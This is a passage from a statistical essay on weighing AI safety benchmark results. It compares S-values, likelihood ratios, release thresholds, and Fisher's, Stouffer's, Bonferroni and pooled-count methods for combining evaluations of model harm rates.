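Safety limits are also one-sided, since the claim is that a rate is above or below some value. Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, showed that p-values agree much better with Bayesian probabilities for one-sided hypotheses than for precise ones. They considered measurements with symmetric errors and priors that peak at the limit and fall away equally on both sides. The lowest probability that any such prior leaves for the tested hypothesis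 equals the p-value. At p = 0.05, the odds against the hypothesis are therefore at most 19 to 1, or 4.2 bits, almost the same as the S-value. They argued that the gap is large for precise hypotheses because critics put half the prior on a single point, which is hardly impartial. James Berger, a co-author of the 2001 bound (and not the Berger of "Casella and Berger"), accepts that the Bayesian and frequentist approaches often give similar numbers for one-sided hypotheses.

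Harm rates close to zero don't fit Casella and Berger's assumptions exactly, but the benchmark example behaves similarly. If a developer spreads belief evenly over rates from 0 to 2%, the 520 clean prompts leave a 0.53% probability that the rate is above 1%, close to the p-value of 0.54%. This agreement depends on the prior, though. If a developer thinks only 0.5% and 1% are realistic rates, and equally plausible, the same prompts leave a 6.8% probability that the rate is 1%.

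### Clean results and single failures

Kaur uses likelihood ratios to work out how much a red-team evaluation could show at most. The evidential ceiling of a test is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between an elevated harm rate and an acceptable one, on a given budget. When a benchmark is used as evidence of safety, a clean result reaches the ceiling. With an elevated rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the ceiling for 520 prompts is 3.8 bits. Rescoring or re-aggregating the outputs can't raise it, because processing data adds no information about where the data came from.

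The most evidence a clean result can supply falls quickly as the harm gets rarer. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can supply one bit in favour of halving the rate only if the elevated rate is above about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that if a harm is rarer than that, larger benchmarks won't help and developers should look for other evidence, but doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare.

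Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful output. In the table below, the lower rate is always half the higher one and the benchmark has 520 prompts. Kaur gives only the size of each likelihood ratio. The table adds the direction of each ratio and the S-value of the clean result.

| Higher rate | Clean result: S-value | Clean result: likelihood ratio | One harmful output: likelihood ratio |
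|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 bits | 3.8 bits for the lower rate | 2.8 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.8 | 1.9 for the lower rate | 0.9 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.38 for the lower rate | 0.63 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.08 | 0.04 for the lower rate | 0.96 for the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.004 for the lower rate | 1.0 for the higher rate |

The order reverses at a rate of about 0.133%, where each result is worth half a bit. The clean result is stronger evidence than the single failure above that rate and weaker evidence below it. For rare harms, a failure approaches one bit, because it is twice as likely at the higher rate and the 519 clean prompts barely change the total. The rate at which the order reverses is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so it would be about 0.0007% for a benchmark with 100,000 prompts.

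The directions in the table weaken Kaur's claim that the reversal shows clean results can outweigh failures. At a rate of 1%, a developer would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. One failure stops being evidence of elevated risk once the rate reaches about 0.267%. The clean result is stronger than a failure that points the other way only when the rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%.

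A single failure can also settle whether the model is able to produce the output at all, which no clean result can do. If a check that reproduces the failure has a 1% chance of a false positive, the likelihood ratio for "able" over "unable" is 100, or 6.6 bits. Kaur warns against comparing this number with those in the table because it concerns a different pair of hypotheses.

Kaur's extension to human red teams provides the clearest case of equal S-values with unequal evidence. Suppose a team would draw a harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but fails against the model under test. The p-value for "this model is dangerous" is 0.1, so the S-value is 3.3 bits, regardless of how often the team would succeed against acceptable models. The likelihood ratio depends on that rate too. If the rate is 10%, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 3.2 bits. A passive benchmark comparing rates of 0.1%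 and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that. If the team would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because its grader flags harmless answers, the likelihood ratio is 0.15/0.1, or 0.6 bits. At 90%, the ratio is 1, or 0 bits.

Following the defenders' advice works here too. In the last case, the S-value against "this model is acceptable" is also 3.3 bits, and a reader who saw both numbers would realise that the failed campaign did not distinguish between the hypotheses. To calculate the second S-value, the developer has to know how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models. Kaur considers this rate harder to estimate than the success rate against dangerous models, which a team can measure on a reference model known to have the capability.

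### From evidence to a release threshold

Likelihood ratios have a practical advantage over S-values, which is that they combine with prior odds by multiplication:

odds of danger after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio of danger to safety

Kaur's decision rule, under which a developer releases only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to L, then becomes a requirement on the test. Here L is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. If O is the odds of danger before the test, the likelihood ratio of danger to safety has to be at most

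τ = 1/(L × O).

The test must provide log2(L × O) bits of evidence in favour of safety. With L = 100 and even prior odds (O = 1), that is 6.6 bits. To reach it, the developer needs 915 clean prompts if the choice is between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, 9,204 if it is between 0.1% and 0.05%, and 92,097 if it is between 0.01% and 0.005%.

The 520 clean prompts supply 3.8 bits and bring even odds down to 1 to 13.7, which isn't enough to release the model. A developer who mistakenly put the S-value of 7.5 bits into the formula would get odds of 1 to 186 and release it. Those odds would be right only if the alternative to a 1% harm rate were a rate of zero.

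Prior odds can matter as much as the test. Suppose similar models have a good record, so the developer starts at 1 to 10 odds of danger. The requirement then falls to 3.3 bits, or 458 clean prompts. The same 520 prompts now exceed that requirement and give final odds of 1 to 137.

Rovetta lets the stakes decide how many bits are enough but gives no formula for the number. Kaur's formula is more precise, but its inputs are often guesses. It needs prior odds, a cost ratio, and the assumption that the true harm rate is one of two values, when it could be some other value, such as 0.7% or 3%. An S-value doesn't depend on any of these inputs, so readers who disagree about them can still agree on the S-value, though they also need the counts to make a decision.

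### Sample size

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, collected 21 criteria for a measure of evidence from statisticians who favour error rates, likelihoods or Bayesian methods. They judge that p-values meet eight of the criteria, partly meet one and fail twelve. They stress that the list isn't a scorecard, because these schools disagree about which criteria matter. E-values, which Ramdas and Grünwald helped to develop, do well in the comparison. The paper groups S-values with p-values in the error-rate school. An S-value is a p-value on a logarithmic scale, so the main verdicts on p-values also apply to S-values.

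One of the failed criteria is sample-size invariance, which requires a given score to represent the same strength of evidence whatever the sample size. Four harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts, an observed rate of 0.4%, give an S-value of 5.7 bits against a limit of 0.1%. In a million prompts, 1,066 harmful outputs give almost exactly the same S-value, even though the observed rate of 0.107% is barely above the limit.

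The smaller evaluation favours a rate of 0.2% over the 0.1% limit by 2.6 bits, but the larger one favours 0.1% over 0.2% by 377 bits. For practical purposes, that rules out 0.2% unless an assumption has failed.

The larger evaluation can still be stronger evidence that the model exceeds the limit. If a developer starts by treating all rates from 0 to 0.2% as equally likely, the probability that the model meets the limit falls to about 7% after the smaller evaluation and to about 2% after the larger. The million prompts also show that the rate is not far above 0.1%, and a single S-value can't convey both facts.

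Defenders of S-values recommend reporting an estimate and an interval as well. An exact 95% interval for the harm rate runs from 0.11% to 1.02% in the smaller evaluation and from 0.100% to 0.113% in the larger. Rovetta calls these compatibility intervals and interprets them as containing the rates against which the data provide less than about 4.3 bits of information. Anyone who sees the intervals will not confuse the two results, but the confusion can return when a developer keeps only the bits, for example to add them up.

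When a hypothesis specifies an exact value, the same p-value can be evidence for or against it, depending on the sample size. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, gave half the prior probability to "the average is exactly zero" and spread the rest over other values in a bell curve. After a p-value of 0.05, the probability that the average is zero is 35% with one observation, 60% with 100, and 82% with 1,000. The S-value is 4.3 bits in all three cases, but with 100 or 1,000 observations the result supports the hypothesis. Casella and Berger's objection to putting half the prior on one point also applies to this example.

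### Coherence and stopping plans

Coherence requires that the evidence against a broad hypothesis, such as a range of harm rates, never exceed the evidence against a narrower one it includes, such as any one value in that range. S-values for a single harm rate meet this requirement. For example, the 520 clean prompts give 3.8 bits against a rate of 0.5% or more and 7.5 bits against the narrower claim of 1% or more.

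When hypotheses involve several quantities, S-values can show less evidence against a claim than against something it implies. In *On some assumptions of the null hypothesis statistical testing*, Patriota compares the claim that two averages are equal with the claim that both are zero, which implies the first. If ten pairs of measurements, with a known variance of 1, have averages of 0.5 and −0.5, the standard test gives p = 0.025, or 5.3 bits, against the averages being equal, but p = 0.082, or 3.6 bits, against both being zero. The discrepancy between data and hypothesis is the same size in both tests, but it is less surprising in the second because that test has to allow for chance variation in two directions instead of one. The same thing can happen when a developer pools tests of several kinds of harm.

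Patriota responds with a different measure, also called the s-value, which restores coherence by allowing for the same number of directions in both tests. It gives 0.082 for each hypothesis here. Defenders of the S-value in bits can reply that each S-value applies to one test of one test model, so nobody should carry it over to another hypothesis by logic alone. Chugg and colleagues point out that Bayes factors can also be incoherent, so coherence is no reason to switch to them.

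Another criterion is whether a measure depends on plans that made no difference to the data. Suppose an evaluation ends with 4 harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts, the fourth of them on the last prompt. If the developer had planned to run 1,000 prompts, the S-value against a rate of 1% or more is 5.1 bits. If the plan was to stop at the fourth harmful output, the p-value is the chance of needing at least 1,000 prompts to reach it, which is 0.010, or 6.6 bits. The likelihood ratio between any two rates is the same under both plans, because the data are the same. Statisticians who favour likelihoods regard the p-value's dependence on the stopping plan as a serious defect. Those who care most about error rates see nothing odd in it, since the plan affects how often a test will mislead and is one of the assumptions in the test model.

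### Evidence against a single hypothesis

S-values also do badly on consistency, the requirement that evidence should settle on the true hypothesis as data accumulate. If a model's harm rate is exactly 1%, the S-value against that rate averages about 1.4 bits however many prompts the developer runs. In the same case, the likelihood ratio between 1% and 0.5% favours 1% more strongly as prompts accumulate, by an average of 28 bits after 10,000 prompts.

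The likelihood ratio has this ability because it compares two hypotheses, so it can't be used without a second one. An S-value needs only one hypothesis, as does the p-value it is computed from. P-values therefore meet the criterion that Chugg and colleagues call single-hypothesis validity, while likelihood ratios and Bayes factors fail it. Many statisticians who favour likelihoods reject the criterion because they think evidence is always a comparison.

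An example in Chugg and colleagues' paper makes the criterion look reasonable. A file compression program like zip should almost never shorten a string of random bits. The chance of it saving 20 bits or more on such a string is at most 1 in 2^20, so if it does, the S-value is at least 20 bits, which is strong evidence that the string wasn't random. One could also describe this result as a likelihood ratio between randomness and a rival hypothesis built from zip's code lengths, although nobody believes that zip describes how the string was produced.

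Developers are in a similar position when they check the assumptions behind an evaluation. A grader may fail on long outputs, or someone may have loaded the wrong version of the model, and nobody can list every such fault in advance and assign a probability to each result under it. Sellke and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods when there is a specific alternative, but for checking a model without one they recommend a p-value converted with their bound. An S-value can show that something in the test model is wrong before anyone has thought of what. Finding the fault then takes further tests, such as having people regrade a sample of the outputs.

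## What adding S-values from independent evaluations gives

Suppose two independent evaluations of the same harm each give 5 bits against the claim that a model's harm rate is 1% or more. The standard method for combining p-values gives about 7 bits for the two results together, which is as surprising as seven heads in a row from a fair coin. A developer who added the S-values would instead report 10 bits, which is as surprising as ten heads in a row.

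### The argument for adding

The argument for adding S-values from independent evaluations, and so reporting 10 bits, is that S-values are surprisals and surprisals of independent events add. They add because the probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

Surprisals of independent events add, and an S-value is the surprisal of a particular event. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, defines that event as the test statistic being at least as large as the value observed. The sum of two S-values from independent evaluations is therefore the surprisal of both evaluations giving results at least as extreme as the ones they gave. For two results of 5 bits, this joint event has a probability of 1/1,024 under the test models, which is 10 bits. The 10 bits are an S-value only if the joint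 event is also the tail region of a single test of both evaluations, which it usually isn't.

The S-values from two independent tests can add up to more than the S-value of the combined data. For example, someone tosses a coin five times to check whether it is loaded towards heads, gets four heads, then tosses it five more times and gets four heads again. The chance of four or more heads in five tosses of a fair coin is 6/32, or 2.4 bits, so the two S-values add up to 4.8 bits. But the ten tosses together gave eight heads, and the chance of eight or more is 56/1,024, or 4.2 bits.

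The 56 sequences include 36 with at least four heads in each set of five. The other 20 have five heads in one set and three in the other. These 20 belong in the tail region because each has eight heads, as many as the observed sequence, but the sum of the S-values leaves them out.

Ranking the results in some other way wouldn't make the sum an S-value for the combined results. A p-value requires one ranking of all possible results, from least to most extreme, so one of any two tail regions must contain the other. The joint event for a pair of results of 5 and 5 bits has a probability of 1/1,024, and so does the joint event for a pair of 6 and 4 bits. But neither event contains the other, so they can't both be tail regions of the same test.

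For independent evaluations, the combined S-value is at most the sum of the separate S-values, and generally less. Mathematicians call this property subadditivity. Any sensible rule for combining two results would count a pair as at least as extreme as the observed pair if each result is at least as extreme as the one observed. The combined p-value therefore can't be lower than the probability of both results being that extreme, which is the product of the separate p-values.

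The preprint of Rafi and Greenland's *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Inference* (2019) listed additivity among the advantages of S-values and described the sum from independent studies as "a measure of the total information against the hypothesis". Greenland and Rafi later called the claim incorrect, because only the test statistic is additive and the combined information is subadditive. The published version makes the narrower claim that one can add S-values "to create simple summary tests".

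### Fisher's method

The statistician Ronald Fisher published the summary test in 1925, long before the S-value was introduced. Its test statistic is the sum of the logarithms of the p-values. Converting that sum to a p-value requires knowing the distribution it would have if every test model were true.

If a p-value is valid in the strict sense, the chance that its S-value in nats is s or more is e^(−s), so the S-value has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Twice the S-value then has a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of two squared independent standard normal variables. If x is the sum of K independent S-values in nats, 2x therefore has a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom.

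The p-value also has a simple formula, which comes from thinking of the S-values as waiting times. When events happen at random at an average rate of one per minute, the waits between them follow the same exponential distribution. K waits add up to more than x minutes exactly when fewer than K events have happened by then. The number of events in x minutes has a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly j events is e^(−x) × x^j/j!. Adding up the chances for j from 0 to K − 1 gives

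p = e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(K−1)/(K−1)!).

The factor e^(−x) is the product of the separate p-values, and the bracketed factor corrects for the larger tail region. In bits, the combined S-value is the sum of the S-values minus the base-2 logarithm of the bracketed factor.

Two results of 5 bits have a sum of 10 bits, or 6.93 nats. The bracket is 1 + 6.93 = 7.93, so

p = 7.93/1,024 = 0.0077

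S = 10 − log2(7.93) ≈ 7.0 bits.

Five results of 1 bit have a sum of 5 bits, or 3.47 nats. The bracket has five terms:

1 + 3.47 + 6.01 + 6.94 + 6.01 ≈ 23.4

p = 23.4/32 = 0.73

S = 5 − log2(23.4) ≈ 0.45 bits.

A result of 1 bit corresponds to a p-value of 0.5, the middle of the range. Five such results are not unusual when the hypothesis is true, so their combined S-value is close to zero.

The waiting times can be actual counts of prompts. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) shows that Fisher's method is the most powerful way to combine exponential waiting times when the question is whether they are longer than the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a developer runs each of two evaluations until the first harmful output, which comes after 345 clean prompts both times. At a harm rate of 1%, the chance of waiting at least that long in one evaluation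 is 0.99^345, or 5.0 bits. Placed end to end, the two runs have one harmful output in the first 691 prompts. At the same harm rate, the chance of at most one is 0.0077, or 7.0 bits, which is also the result from Fisher's method.

A developer who treats the product of the p-values as a p-value will raise false alarms too often. When the hypothesis is true, the product falls below 0.05 about 20% of the time with two evaluations and 82% of the time with five.

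The CBU statistics Wiki's *Combining p-values by Stouffer's (preferred) and Fisher's (legacy) methods* includes code for Fisher's formula, with an example that combines six p-values: 0.1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Their S-values add up to 22.2 bits, but the combined p-value is 0.0021, or 8.9 bits.

Greenland and Rafi point out that Fisher's method tests all the test models at once. Evaluations with different background assumptions can still be summed, but a large combined S-value then means only that at least one of the test models is wrong in some way. The results must also be independent, and the number of evaluations must not depend on earlier results.

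### The noise in a long list of evaluations

Even when a hypothesis is true, a valid test of it yields 1.44 bits against it on average. Adding S-values also adds this noise from every evaluation, and the table shows how quickly it builds up.

| Number of evaluations | Average sum if the hypothesis is true (bits) | Sum needed for a combined p-value of 0.05 (bits) | Combined S-value when the sum is 20 bits |
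|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 0.1 |

With 20 evaluations, the S-values add up to 28.9 bits on average even when the tested hypothesis is true. If that sum were treated as a single S-value, it would correspond to a p-value of one in 485 million. Fisher's method, which accounts for the number of evaluations, converts it to 1.1 bits. A sum of 20 bits is strong evidence against the hypothesis if it comes from one evaluation but no evidence if it comes from 20, so a sum can't be interpreted without the number of evaluations.

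Greenland and Rafi note that in the 1950s the statistician I. J. Good did the equivalent of subtracting the average noise, taking 1 nat off each surprisal. They decided against this because it makes any result below 1 nat negative. Subtraction also gives different answers from Fisher's method. For ten evaluations with a sum of 20 bits, it leaves 5.6 bits, compared with 3.1 in the table. For the five results of 1 bit, it leaves −2.2.

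The figures in the table assume strictly valid p-values. Benchmark counts give conservative p-values, which produce less noise. For example, the 200-prompt benchmark with a limit of 1% averaged 1.07 bits for a model exactly at the limit, so 20 such benchmarks would total about 21 bits on average instead of 28.9. Fisher's method won't overstate the evidence when p-values are conservative, but it can badly understate it, most of all when results are clean.

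### Why clean results add exactly

Suppose a model produces no harmful output on two independent sets of 520 prompts, drawn from the same source and judged by the same standard. Each set gives 7.54 bits against a harm rate of 1% or more. Pooled, they are one clean run of 1,040 prompts, with a p-value of

0.99^1,040 = 0.99^520 × 0.99^520

and an S-value of 15.08 bits. This is exactly the sum.

The objection to adding was that the combined tail region contains results outside the joint event. Here there are none. Zero harmful outputs is the most extreme result possible, so the tail region of each evaluation contains only that result. The pooled tail region contains only zero harmful outputs in 1,040 prompts, which is the same as zero in both sets. In general, if K evaluations of n₁, n₂, …, n_K prompts are all clean, then

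S = −(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K) × log2(1 − θ),

where θ is the limit in the danger hypothesis.

Similarly, on the coin-toss scale, five heads in a row followed by five more make ten in a row, and 5 + 5 = 10 bits. Both versions of Rafi and Greenland's paper explain bits with runs of heads, the one kind of result for which bits add. This may have made the general claim seem more natural than it was.

Fisher's method gives only 11.6 bits for the two sets of 520 prompts because it allows for results that could not have happened. Its tail region includes every pair of p-values with a product at least as small as the observed one, such as 0.00003 from one evaluation and 0.9 from the other. But 520 prompts can't give a p-value below 0.0054 against a rate of 1% or more, so that pair is impossible.

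The loss from Fisher's method is much greater when the evaluations are short. A clean benchmark of 100 prompts supplies 1.45 bits, so ten of them sum to 14.5 bits, which is also the correct S-value for 1,000 clean prompts. Fisher's method gives 1.1 bits for the same ten benchmarks.

S-values add up exactly only when the evaluations are independent, concern the same harm rate and use the same limit. A developer can't add 7.5 bits against a rate of 1% or more to bits against a rate of 0.1% or more, and clean results on different harms need separate treatment.

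### One harmful output, and how to split a benchmark

A single harmful output breaks the equality between the sum and the pooled S-value. Suppose the first set of 520 prompts is clean, as before, but the second contains one harmful output. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at most one harmful output in 520 prompts is 0.0336, so the second set gives 4.9 bits and the sum is 12.4 bits. Pooling the sets gives one harmful output in 1,040 prompts, for which the p-value is 0.00033, or 11.6 bits. The sum is larger because it leaves out the case in which the harmful output turns up in the first set instead of the second, which the pooled p-value includes.

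Since the whole benchmark has only one correct p-value, the sum must depend on how the developer divides the prompts. The table uses the same 1,040 outputs throughout, one of which is harmful.

| Division of the prompts | Sum of S-values against a rate of 1% or more |
|---|---|
| One evaluation of 1,040 prompts | 11.6 bits |
| Two of 520 | 12.4 |
| Ten of 104 | 14.0 |
| 1,040 of one prompt each | 15.1 |

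With one prompt per evaluation, the harmful output contributes 0 bits instead of the 0.0145 a clean output would have contributed, so the total is only 0.0145 bits lower than if every output had been clean.

Splitting an evaluation can exaggerate evidence against a model's safety even more. Four harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts gave 5.7 bits against a rate of 0.1% or less. If the developer had divided the prompts into four batches of 250, with one harmful output in each, each batch would give 2.2 bits and the sum would be 8.7. If every prompt were its own evaluation, each harmful output would have a p-value of 0.001, and the four would add up to 39.9 bits. A model with a rate of exactly 0.1% would average about 10 bits by this method.

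Chugg and colleagues use the term dynamic consistency for the requirement that a sample give the same evidence whether one analyses it whole or in parts. Fisher's method combines independent p-values, but p-values don't meet this stricter requirement. Likelihood ratios do, because the likelihood ratio of a whole sample is the product of the ratios of its independent parts. The 1,040 outputs favour a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by 6.6 bits. The clean set contributes 3.8 of those bits and the other set 2.8, and any other division of the outputs gives the same total.

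### When the difference is small

Adding does little harm when there are few evaluations and each supplies many bits. For two equal results, the correction grows much more slowly than the sum:

| Two results of | Sum | Combined S-value (Fisher) | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 10 | 7.0 | 70% |
| 20 bits | 40 | 35.2 | 88% |
| 100 bits | 200 | 192.9 | 96% |

Littell and Folks proved a general version of this in 1973, and *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (Fang, Chang and Tseng, 2022) explains and extends it. The proof compares methods by their exact slope, which measures how fast the evidence accumulates. The slope is the value that −(2/n) × ln(p) approaches as the sample size n grows when the hypothesis is false. For a test of whether an average is zero, using data with a variance of 1 and a true average of μ, the slope is μ², so the S-value grows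 by about 0.72 × μ² bits per observation. A method with twice the slope of another needs about half as much data to reach the same very small p-value.

No combination of independent tests can have a larger slope than the sum of their separate slopes, weighted by sample size. Fisher's method reaches that maximum, so with enough data in each evaluation, its combined S-value grows as fast as the sum of the S-values, and the correction becomes a negligible fraction of that sum.

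This result offers limited reassurance for safety evaluations because it assumes a fixed number of evaluations, each growing in size. Developers often add more benchmarks of similar length instead. Twenty results of 5 bits each add up to 100 bits, but their combined S-value is only 40.1 bits, or 2.0 bits per result, compared with 3.5 bits per result when there are two. As the number of 5-bit results increases, the combined S-value per result falls towards 1.8 bits.

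In practice, adding two results of, for example, 20 bits each is harmless, because hardly any decision would depend on whether the total is 35 or 40 bits.

### Stouffer's method

Stouffer's method, which dates from 1949, is a valid alternative to Fisher's method for combining p-values. It converts each p-value into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a normal distribution has that probability. It then adds the z-scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of evaluations, which gives a z-score for the evaluations as a whole.

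Stouffer's method combines z-scores. A p-value of 1/32 has a z-score of 1.86, and two of them give a combined z-score of 2.63 and a p-value of 0.0042. That is 7.9 bits, compared with 7.0 under Fisher's method. Fisher's method gives more bits when the results disagree. If one evaluation gives 10 bits and the other has a p-value of 0.9, Fisher's method gives 7.1 bits and Stouffer's gives 3.3. A p-value above 0.5 has a negative z-score, so in Stouffer's method it cancels some of the evidence from the other evaluation, while in Fisher's it adds very little.

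The CBU statistics Wiki calls Stouffer's method "preferred" and Fisher's "legacy", and says that Fisher's behaves inappropriately, without giving examples. The theory doesn't support a general preference. Allan Birnbaum showed in 1954 that every rule under which smaller p-values always count as stronger evidence is best against some alternative. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, who describe this result, worked out the alternatives for the common rules. Fisher's method is most powerful if the p-values have a density proportional to p^(a−1), with a between 0 and 1. Sellke and colleagues used this family, in which p-values are concentrated near zero, for their bound. Stouffer's method is most powerful if each test measures the same shift in a normally distributed quantity.

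The second description fits repeated measurements of one effect, which is why Stouffer's method often does well in pooled studies. One can also weight the z-scores so that large studies count for more. *Optimally weighted Z test* describes 2005 simulations in which Michael Whitlock checked how closely combined p-values matched the p-value from pooling the raw data. The weighted version of Stouffer's method did better than both the unweighted version and Fisher's method.

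Stouffer's method does worse when only some of the evaluations detect anything. If two equally large tests have known variance and only one has a real effect, the combined slope is half the maximum, so Stouffer's method eventually needs about twice as much data as Fisher's. Fisher's method is also weaker when real effects are rare. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, it was the most powerful of the methods designed for this setting when more than half of the tests had a real effect, but versions that concentrate on the smallest p-values were clearly better when fewer than 30% did.

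Stouffer's method has another problem with benchmark counts. A benchmark with no harmful outputs has a p-value of 1 against the safety hypothesis, so its z-score is minus infinity, and that one result would cancel the evidence from any number of harmful outputs on other benchmarks. Fisher's method avoids this problem because a p-value of 1 adds 0 bits to the sum.

### Pooling the counts

When several evaluations measure the same harm rate, it is usually best for the developer to add up the prompts and the harmful outputs and calculate one p-value from the totals. The table compares this with the other methods. The first three rows show tests of a rate of 1% or more, and the last shows a test of a rate of 0.1% or less.

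| Results | Sum of S-values | Fisher | Stouffer | Pooled counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets of 520 prompts, both clean | 15.1 bits | 11.6 | 12.7 | 15.1 |
| Two sets of 520, one harmful output in total | 12.4 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| Ten sets of 100, all clean | 14.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 14.5 |
| Four sets of 250, one harmful output in each | 8.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

Pooling gives the most bits of the three valid methods in every row. The difference in power can be large. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 0.2%, and the developer wants to reject a rate of 1% or more with a p-value below 0.05, using ten benchmarks of 100 prompts each. With pooled counts, the model passes if it produces four or fewer harmful outputs in the 1,000 prompts, which has a 95% chance of happening. With Fisher's method, it cannot pass, because the combined p-value is 0.45 even if none of the ten benchmarks produces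 a harmful output.

Some of the advantage comes from avoiding the coarse p-values of short benchmarks. The rest comes from assuming that the harm rate is the same in every evaluation, an assumption that neither Fisher's method nor the plain sum uses. Greenland and Rafi explain this second part with squared z-scores. Suppose five studies each find an average one standard error above zero, so the squares add up to 5. If the true averages could all be different, the sum has 5 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.42, or 1.3 bits. If the true average is the same in all five studies, the combined test has 1 degree of freedom, and the p-value is 0.025, or 5.3 bits.

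Greenland and Rafi also warn that tests that assume a common effect can lose power if the assumption is badly wrong. Suppose a model gives no harmful outputs on 1,000 easy prompts but five on 100 difficult ones. The difficult prompts alone give 8.2 bits against a harm rate of 1% or less. Combining the two evaluations with Fisher's method gives 5.4 bits. Pooling the prompts gives only 0.02 bits, because five harmful outputs in 1,100 prompts is fewer than the 11 expected at a 1% rate.

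The 0.02 bits are correct for the average rate over a mixture of ten parts easy prompts to one part difficult, but a developer can learn almost nothing from them about the difficult prompts. Before pooling, a developer needs a reason to think that the evaluations sample the same kind of prompt, or that the mixture resembles what users will send. Choosing the method before seeing the results is also important, since a developer who tries all three and reports the largest S-value will overstate the evidence.

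## Combining evaluations of different harms

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it for several harms, such as insults, fraud and help with weapons. Each harm has its own rate and its own limit, so pooling the counts would not show whether each rate is within its limit. How a developer can use the separate S-values depends on which claim the bits are meant to be evidence against.

### Evidence against "safe in every category"

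The claim that a model is safe in every category is false if the safety hypothesis fails for even one harm. Fisher's method, which converts the sum of the S-values into one p-value, is a valid test of this claim when the evaluations are independent. Greenland and Rafi call the method "rarely optimal" because it ignores any relations among the test models. It performs especially badly when one category is much worse than the rest.

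Suppose a developer tests a model in ten harm categories. The first test gives a p-value of 0.001, or 10 bits against the hypothesis that the model is safe in that category, and the other nine each give 0.5, or 1 bit. The S-values sum to 19 bits, which is not unusual, because the sum averages 14.4 bits when all ten hypotheses are true. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.156, or 2.7 bits against "safe in all ten". But "safe in all ten" entails "safe in the first", which has 10 bits against it, so the two S-values are incoherent: a hypothesis should have at least as much evidence against it as any hypothesis it entails.

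The developer could instead use only the smallest p-value, 0.001, but can't report its 10 bits uncorrected, because the largest of ten S-values tends to be high even when every hypothesis is true. The largest then averages 4.2 bits, compared with 1.4 for a single category chosen in advance. A Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of ten p-values is 0.001 or lower is at most 10 × 0.001, so the corrected p-value is 0.01, or 6.6 bits. In general, the correction subtracts log2(K) bits from the largest of K S-values, and it doesn't require the tests to be independent.

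| S-values in ten categories | Sum | Fisher | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 bits, nine of 1 bit | 19.0 bits | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| One of 10 bits, nine of 0 bits | 10.0 | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| Ten of 4.3 bits | 43.2 | 17.1 | 1.0 |

The second row is more worrying for safety evaluations, since a benchmark with no harmful outputs gives 0 bits against the safety hypothesis. Under Fisher's method, a developer could hide a serious failure by adding nine benchmarks that the model passes easily. The Bonferroni correction has the opposite weakness, because it uses only one result even when ten results of 4.3 bits together are strong evidence of a problem on at least one benchmark.

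A developer who worries most about one harm can also divide the correction unevenly, if it sets the shares before seeing the results. If help with weapons gets half of the allowance for false alarms and nine other harms split the rest equally, the weapons result loses 1 bit and each of the others loses 4.2. A weapons result of 10 bits would then leave 9 bits against the conjunction.

### Finding the category that failed

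A developer who rejects the hypothesis "safe in every category" may still not know which category is unsafe. For example, if two categories each have a p-value of 0.06, Fisher's method combines them into a p-value of 0.024, which is below 0.05 even though neither original p-value is.

A procedure is consonant if, whenever it rejects the conjunction, it also rejects at least one of the separate hypotheses. *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses* (2025) explains that weighted Bonferroni procedures are designed to be consonant. The paper's own test gives up consonance in exchange for power. In large samples with two hypotheses, it outperforms the test based on the smallest p-value, and in simulations the advantage was greatest when the p-values had a moderate or negative correlation. However, according to the paper, if the new test rejects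 the conjunction but none of its parts, it no longer works as a test for "any effect".

Knowing that something is wrong may be enough to justify delaying a release. To fix the model, though, the developer has to know where the problem is, so the Bonferroni result is more useful when it is available. In the example with 10 bits in one category, it identifies that category as well as rejecting the conjunction.

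### Evidence for "safe in every category"

Developers more often want to argue the opposite, that the model is safe in every category. Suppose one has clean results on three harms, each with a limit of 1%:

| Harm | Clean prompts | S-value against a rate of 1% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 2,000 | 29.0 bits |
| Fraud | 520 | 7.5 |
| Weapons | 300 | 4.3 |

The bits add up to 40.9. If the evaluations are independent, this sum is a correct S-value because all three results are clean. But it measures evidence against the hypothesis that the rate is 1% or more for all three harms. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the rate is below 1% for at least one of them, which might be insults.

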